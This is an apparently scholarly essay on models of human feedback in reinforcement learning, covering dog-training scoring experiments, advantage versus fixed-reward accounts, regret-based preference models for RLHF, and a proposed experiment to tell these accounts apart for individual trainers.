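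The high correlation between trainers' daily ratings of the dog and its true ability does not rule out an impression that changes this slowly, because a correlation ignores the level of the ratings. If the trainer who closes 10 percent of the gap reported her impression honestly, her ratings over the first five days would correlate at 0.95 with the dog's true ability, although she would rate the dog at only 0.22 on day 5, when it was perfect. The reported correlation was 0.93. In the shorter experiment, her correlation over the first seven days would be 0.88, a little below the reported 0.95, which is mild evidence against a lag this long. The average rating on the last perfect day would be much better evidence. If it was near the top of the scale, trainers knew that the dog was reliable and praised it anyway.

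A lagging impression can also explain why trainers scolded a steadily middling dog, if they began with high expectations. Suppose a trainer expects behavior worth 8, and over two walks her expectation moves halfway toward what she sees. After two bad walks, worth 0, she expects 4, so a middling step, worth 6, scores +2. After two middling walks she expects 7, and the same step scores −1. After two good walks, worth 10, she expects 9, and it scores −3. These signs are right for all three groups, but the example puts the degrading group below the steady group, whereas the real degrading group scored slightly above it.

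A trainer whose baseline is the average of the dog's habitual performance and a permanent standard of 8 would give exactly the same three scores. The two explanations predict different scores only later. If the trainer instead starts with an expectation that fades as evidence accumulates, her praise for a flawless dog eventually falls to zero. With the permanent standard, her baseline would settle at 9, so she would keep giving +1 for a step worth 10. Seven perfect days are too few to tell these explanations apart, and a straight line fitted to the scores would hide any leveling off.

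The lagging account also works only if trainers started with low expectations in Ho and colleagues' experiment and high ones in MacGlashan and colleagues'. That may be reasonable, since MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers were told that their dog had already had some training. But the account is hard to refute if we can choose a new starting point for each experiment.

Research on ratings suggests another mixture, in which the trainer's opinion of each behavior stays fixed but her use of the scale changes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites work on "response shift", a change over time in the internal standard people use when rating. Its method allows for this by offering several grades of poor behavior early in training and merging them into one as the agent improves, but its mathematical guarantees assume that each rating reflects a fixed hidden reward without error.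 If only the trainer's use of the scale changes, her scores for all actions should shift together and keep their order, whereas a bonus for improvement could raise a middling action above its usual rank.

### Averages can describe nobody

All of these comparisons use group averages, which can hide differences between trainers. The improving group's average of 9.8 could come from every trainer giving a score near 10, or from 60 percent giving +25 and 40 percent giving −13. The group's high median and wide spread suggest something closer to the second case, with some trainers judging by improvement and others by a fixed standard. If so, no single formula will describe the group, however many terms it has.

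To find out which model describes a trainer, a researcher has to fit each model to the trainer's scores. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to those scores. A flexible model can reach a high likelihood by fitting chance variation, so held-out prediction is a fairer test. The researcher estimates the model's parameters from some of the scores, then measures how much probability the model assigns to the rest.

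The main results of the dog, rat, Tetris and maze experiments are averages, correlations, clusters of similar trainers and measures of how well agents learned, not held-out comparisons of the three models for individual trainers. Georgiou and colleagues came closest with their partial-credit formula for the card game Set, but they didn't compare it with a formula that used the robot's history. In 2015, Ho and colleagues compared formal models and concluded that people's scores supported an "action-feedback" model over a reward-maximizing one. Neither model compares an action with the learner's current habits, so their comparison didn't include the advantage model.

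Simulated trainers can't fill this gap, because a simulated trainer follows whatever rule its programmer chose.

An agent's success is also poor evidence about how its trainer gives feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* compares agents trained in Minecraft with Deep COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage, and Deep TAMER, which treats it as a reward. The algorithms also differ in that TAMER fits a model of the trainer's reward, while COACH adjusts the policy directly. Deep COACH accepts only scores of −1, 0 and +1, which guide the direction of policy changes. Any trainer whose scores usually have the right sign could therefore train it well, whether or not the size of her praise matches an advantage.

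*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyzes whether E-COACH, a variant of COACH, converges (that is, whether its learning settles down) under reward, policy and advantage feedback. The argument for advantage feedback relies on advantages averaging out to zero, so scores given after a step cancel out on average and don't distort the credit for that step. Because E-COACH can handle all three kinds of feedback, successful learning with it doesn't show which kind the trainer gave.

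Unintentional feedback might avoid this problem. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the faces of 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for a passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but the researchers did not ask them to teach. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three objects by reward. Only one did significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests.

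Cui and colleagues list reward, optimality and advantage as things a face might reveal, and they trained their own network to predict reward. Because the taxi followed a predefined path and the rewards were known, a researcher could train one network for each target and compare their predictions for new observers. The result would depend on how the researcher defined the policy behind that path, and faces may express hope or surprise as well as judgment. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) instead uses recordings of brain activity, labeled by how well the agent is doing. One label is the error between the agent's action and the choices of several near-optimal policies, a fixed standard that does not depend on what the agent usually does.

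### Choosing between clips: total reward or regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) formally compares two explanations of how people choose between two short clips of behavior, a kind of comparison that is missing for praise and punishment. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. The alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning how much worse its decisions are than the best possible ones.

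In symbols, let V* and Q* be the forecasts of future reward for an agent that behaves optimally from then on. The regret of a clip is

Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)], summing over its steps.

The probability that a person chooses clip 1 over clip 2 is then

1 / (1 + e^−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)).

The partial-return model uses the same formula with the difference in total reward in place of the difference in regret.

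In the study, people judged clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van lost 1 point for an ordinary move, gained 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Suppose the van starts four cells from the destination and drives two cells closer in one clip and two cells away in the other. It loses 2 points in both clips, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Driving closer has no regret, and driving away has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to return. Before any rescaling, the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will choose the clip where the van drives closer.

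Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, taught them the point values as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and asked each person about 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The researchers estimated one scaling factor for each model and tested it on choices left out of the estimate.

| Model | Average loss on held-out choices (lower is better) | Equivalent probability per choice |
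|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, and the last column converts it back to a probability. Part of the loss is unavoidable because people could answer "same", and no model using this formula can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie. The gap between the models is small for any one choice but adds up to about 90 units of log-likelihood over the whole data set. That would be overwhelming evidence for regret if the choices were independent, but each person made about 36 of them. The figures also pool everyone's choices, so they don't show how many people followed each model.

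A second analysis supports the conclusion. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). They evidently considered where the van ended up as well as the points it had collected. The choice of clips did not favor regret, since Knox and colleagues had collected some of them only to help the partial-return model learn.

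This result does not support the advantage model, even though regret is an advantage with its sign reversed. Regret is measured against the best policy rather than the agent's current one, so a clip has the same regret whether a beginner or an expert produced it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* is also ambiguous about which policy is the baseline, describing feedback as an evaluation of an action "in the context of its current behavior" and elsewhere as a judgment relative to "the trainer's desired policy".

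Choices between clips are also a poor way to find out which baseline people use. If both clips start in the same situation, an advantage trainer subtracts the same V from each, which cancels in the comparison. The agent's habits could still influence her choice by changing what she expects to happen after the clip ends. In the model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people add the reward inside a clip to V, their own estimate of the reward that will follow, which need not assume perfect behavior. A viewer who expects a delivery van to reach its destination would value a clip that ends near it more than a viewer who has watched the same van drive past it all morning. Showing the same pairs of clips to both viewers would be a simple test of whether preferences depend on the agent's policy.

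### What later preference studies added

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) follows up the regret result by examining what goes wrong when a program assumes that people's choices reflect partial return. If the choices reflect regret instead, the program will learn the optimal advantage and treat it as a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar error when a learner treats comparative praise as a fixed reward.

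People's choices also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people's choices in the delivery game toward either partial return or regret without changing what people valued. They compared each treatment with an untreated group.

| Treatment | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
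|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage choices based on regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small. The statistical test compared choices rather than people, so a few unusual people among the nine could have strongly influenced the results.

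Another version of the experiment had tunnels that sent the van to a random location, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge where the van ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices toward regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people failed to transfer regret to a new game because calculating it had tired them. Training may also have had little room to shift their preferences, since untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return. The follow-up therefore supports the earlier finding that untrained people lean toward regret, but how strongly they do so depends on the instructions.

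This work didn't vary how well the agent had behaved before, so it doesn't show whether a person's standard changes with the learner's behavior. It does suggest why experiments on praise might disagree. Ho and colleagues asked people to teach a dog to get home, while MacGlashan and colleagues asked for speed and described three grades of dog. If changing a few words can shift people's choices between clips, these differences in instructions could plausibly affect whether people score the dog against a fixed standard or against its earlier behavior.

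### An experiment that could decide

Analyzing the scores that Ho and colleagues collected on the day of the dog's relapse would be an easy first step. A stronger experiment would have each trainer score the same actions when the agent has different habits, so that a researcher could fit the models to each trainer separately.

The task could be the three-action choice used earlier, with a scripted dog that starts every walk on the same tile and takes a route worth 0, 6 or 10 points. Trainers would learn the points beforehand, as people learned what each move was worth in the delivery game, so the researcher would know the value of each route. The points might push trainers toward a fixed standard, so a second version should leave them out and ask people at the end what each route is worth.

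The main factor would be the dog's habit. In each block of 20 walks, the dog would take its habitual route 14 times and each of the others 3 times, in random order. Each trainer would see six blocks, two for each habit, and the order would vary between trainers so that every habit appears equally often early and late. The session would end with 40 walks on which the dog always takes the best route. Each trainer would give 160 scores, about two and a half times as many as in Ho and colleagues' longer scripted experiment, but each score needs only one movement of a slider. Trainers would have to score every walk, so there would be no missing scores to interpret.

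The models predict different scores for the middling route:

| Model | Dog usually takes the worst route | Dog usually takes the middling route | Dog usually takes the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Any score | The same score | The same score |
| Optimality label | "Wrong" | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |
| Advantage over current policy | +3.6 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Half a permanent standard of 8, half the dog's habits | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
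| Label plus a bonus for improvement only | "Wrong" plus a bonus | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |

The 40 flawless walks at the end would distinguish between two explanations that the middling route can't. Praise should fall to zero during these walks if the trainer's impression of the agent only lags behind its behavior, but level off above zero if she judges the agent against a permanent standard.

Three groups of trainers would help rule out other explanations. For the main group of 120, the dog's habits would change as described. For another 60, the dog would keep one habit for all 160 walks, with 20 trainers for each habit. Any drift in their scores after the first block or so, once they know the dog, must come from the length of the session. The last 60 would watch two dogs. A brown dog would take the habitual routes, and some of the walks in between would go to a white dog that usually takes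 the middling route. If trainers score the white dog's middling route higher when the brown dog is behaving badly, the cause is contrast, because the white dog's own habits haven't changed. With groups of 60, we would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 78 percent of the time.

The researcher also needs to know what each trainer believes the dog will do. After every ten walks, trainers would predict how many of the next ten the dog will spend on each route. The researcher can then calculate the advantage from the trainer's estimate of the policy as well as from the script. Answering these questions may itself make trainers think about the dog's habits, so half of each group should answer them only once, at the end.

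For each trainer, the analysis would fit the following accounts to her scores:

1. a fixed reward for each route
2. a right-or-wrong label with an error rate
3. an advantage over the dog's true policy
4. an advantage over the policy she predicted
5. an advantage over an impression that lags at a rate estimated from her scores
6. a label plus improvement, with and without a penalty for decline
7. a mixture of a permanent standard and the dog's habits.

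Every model should include a term for time, so that the raters' tiredness doesn't count as evidence for or against any of them. Since people tend to stop the slider at its labeled marks, the analysis should treat the scores as ordered grades instead of exact quantities.

The researcher would fit each account to five of the six blocks, predict the scores in the block left out, and repeat this for every block. The researcher would leave out whole blocks because neighboring scores resemble each other, so any model could predict a single missing score fairly well. The account with the highest held-out likelihood best describes that trainer, and the group result is the share of trainers that each account describes best.

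The design gives just enough scores per person for this to be feasible. Each trainer scores the middling route six times when the dog is usually bad and six times when it is usually good. If her scores for the same step under the same habit have a standard deviation of 15 on a 100-point slider, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 8.7 points. MacGlashan and colleagues found a difference of 20.6 between their improving and degrading groups, which would be about 2.4 standard errors for one person.

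Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should use simulated trainers to generate scores from each account and check that the analysis identifies the right one. If the analysis confuses a lagging impression with a permanent standard, the flawless run at the end needs to be longer.
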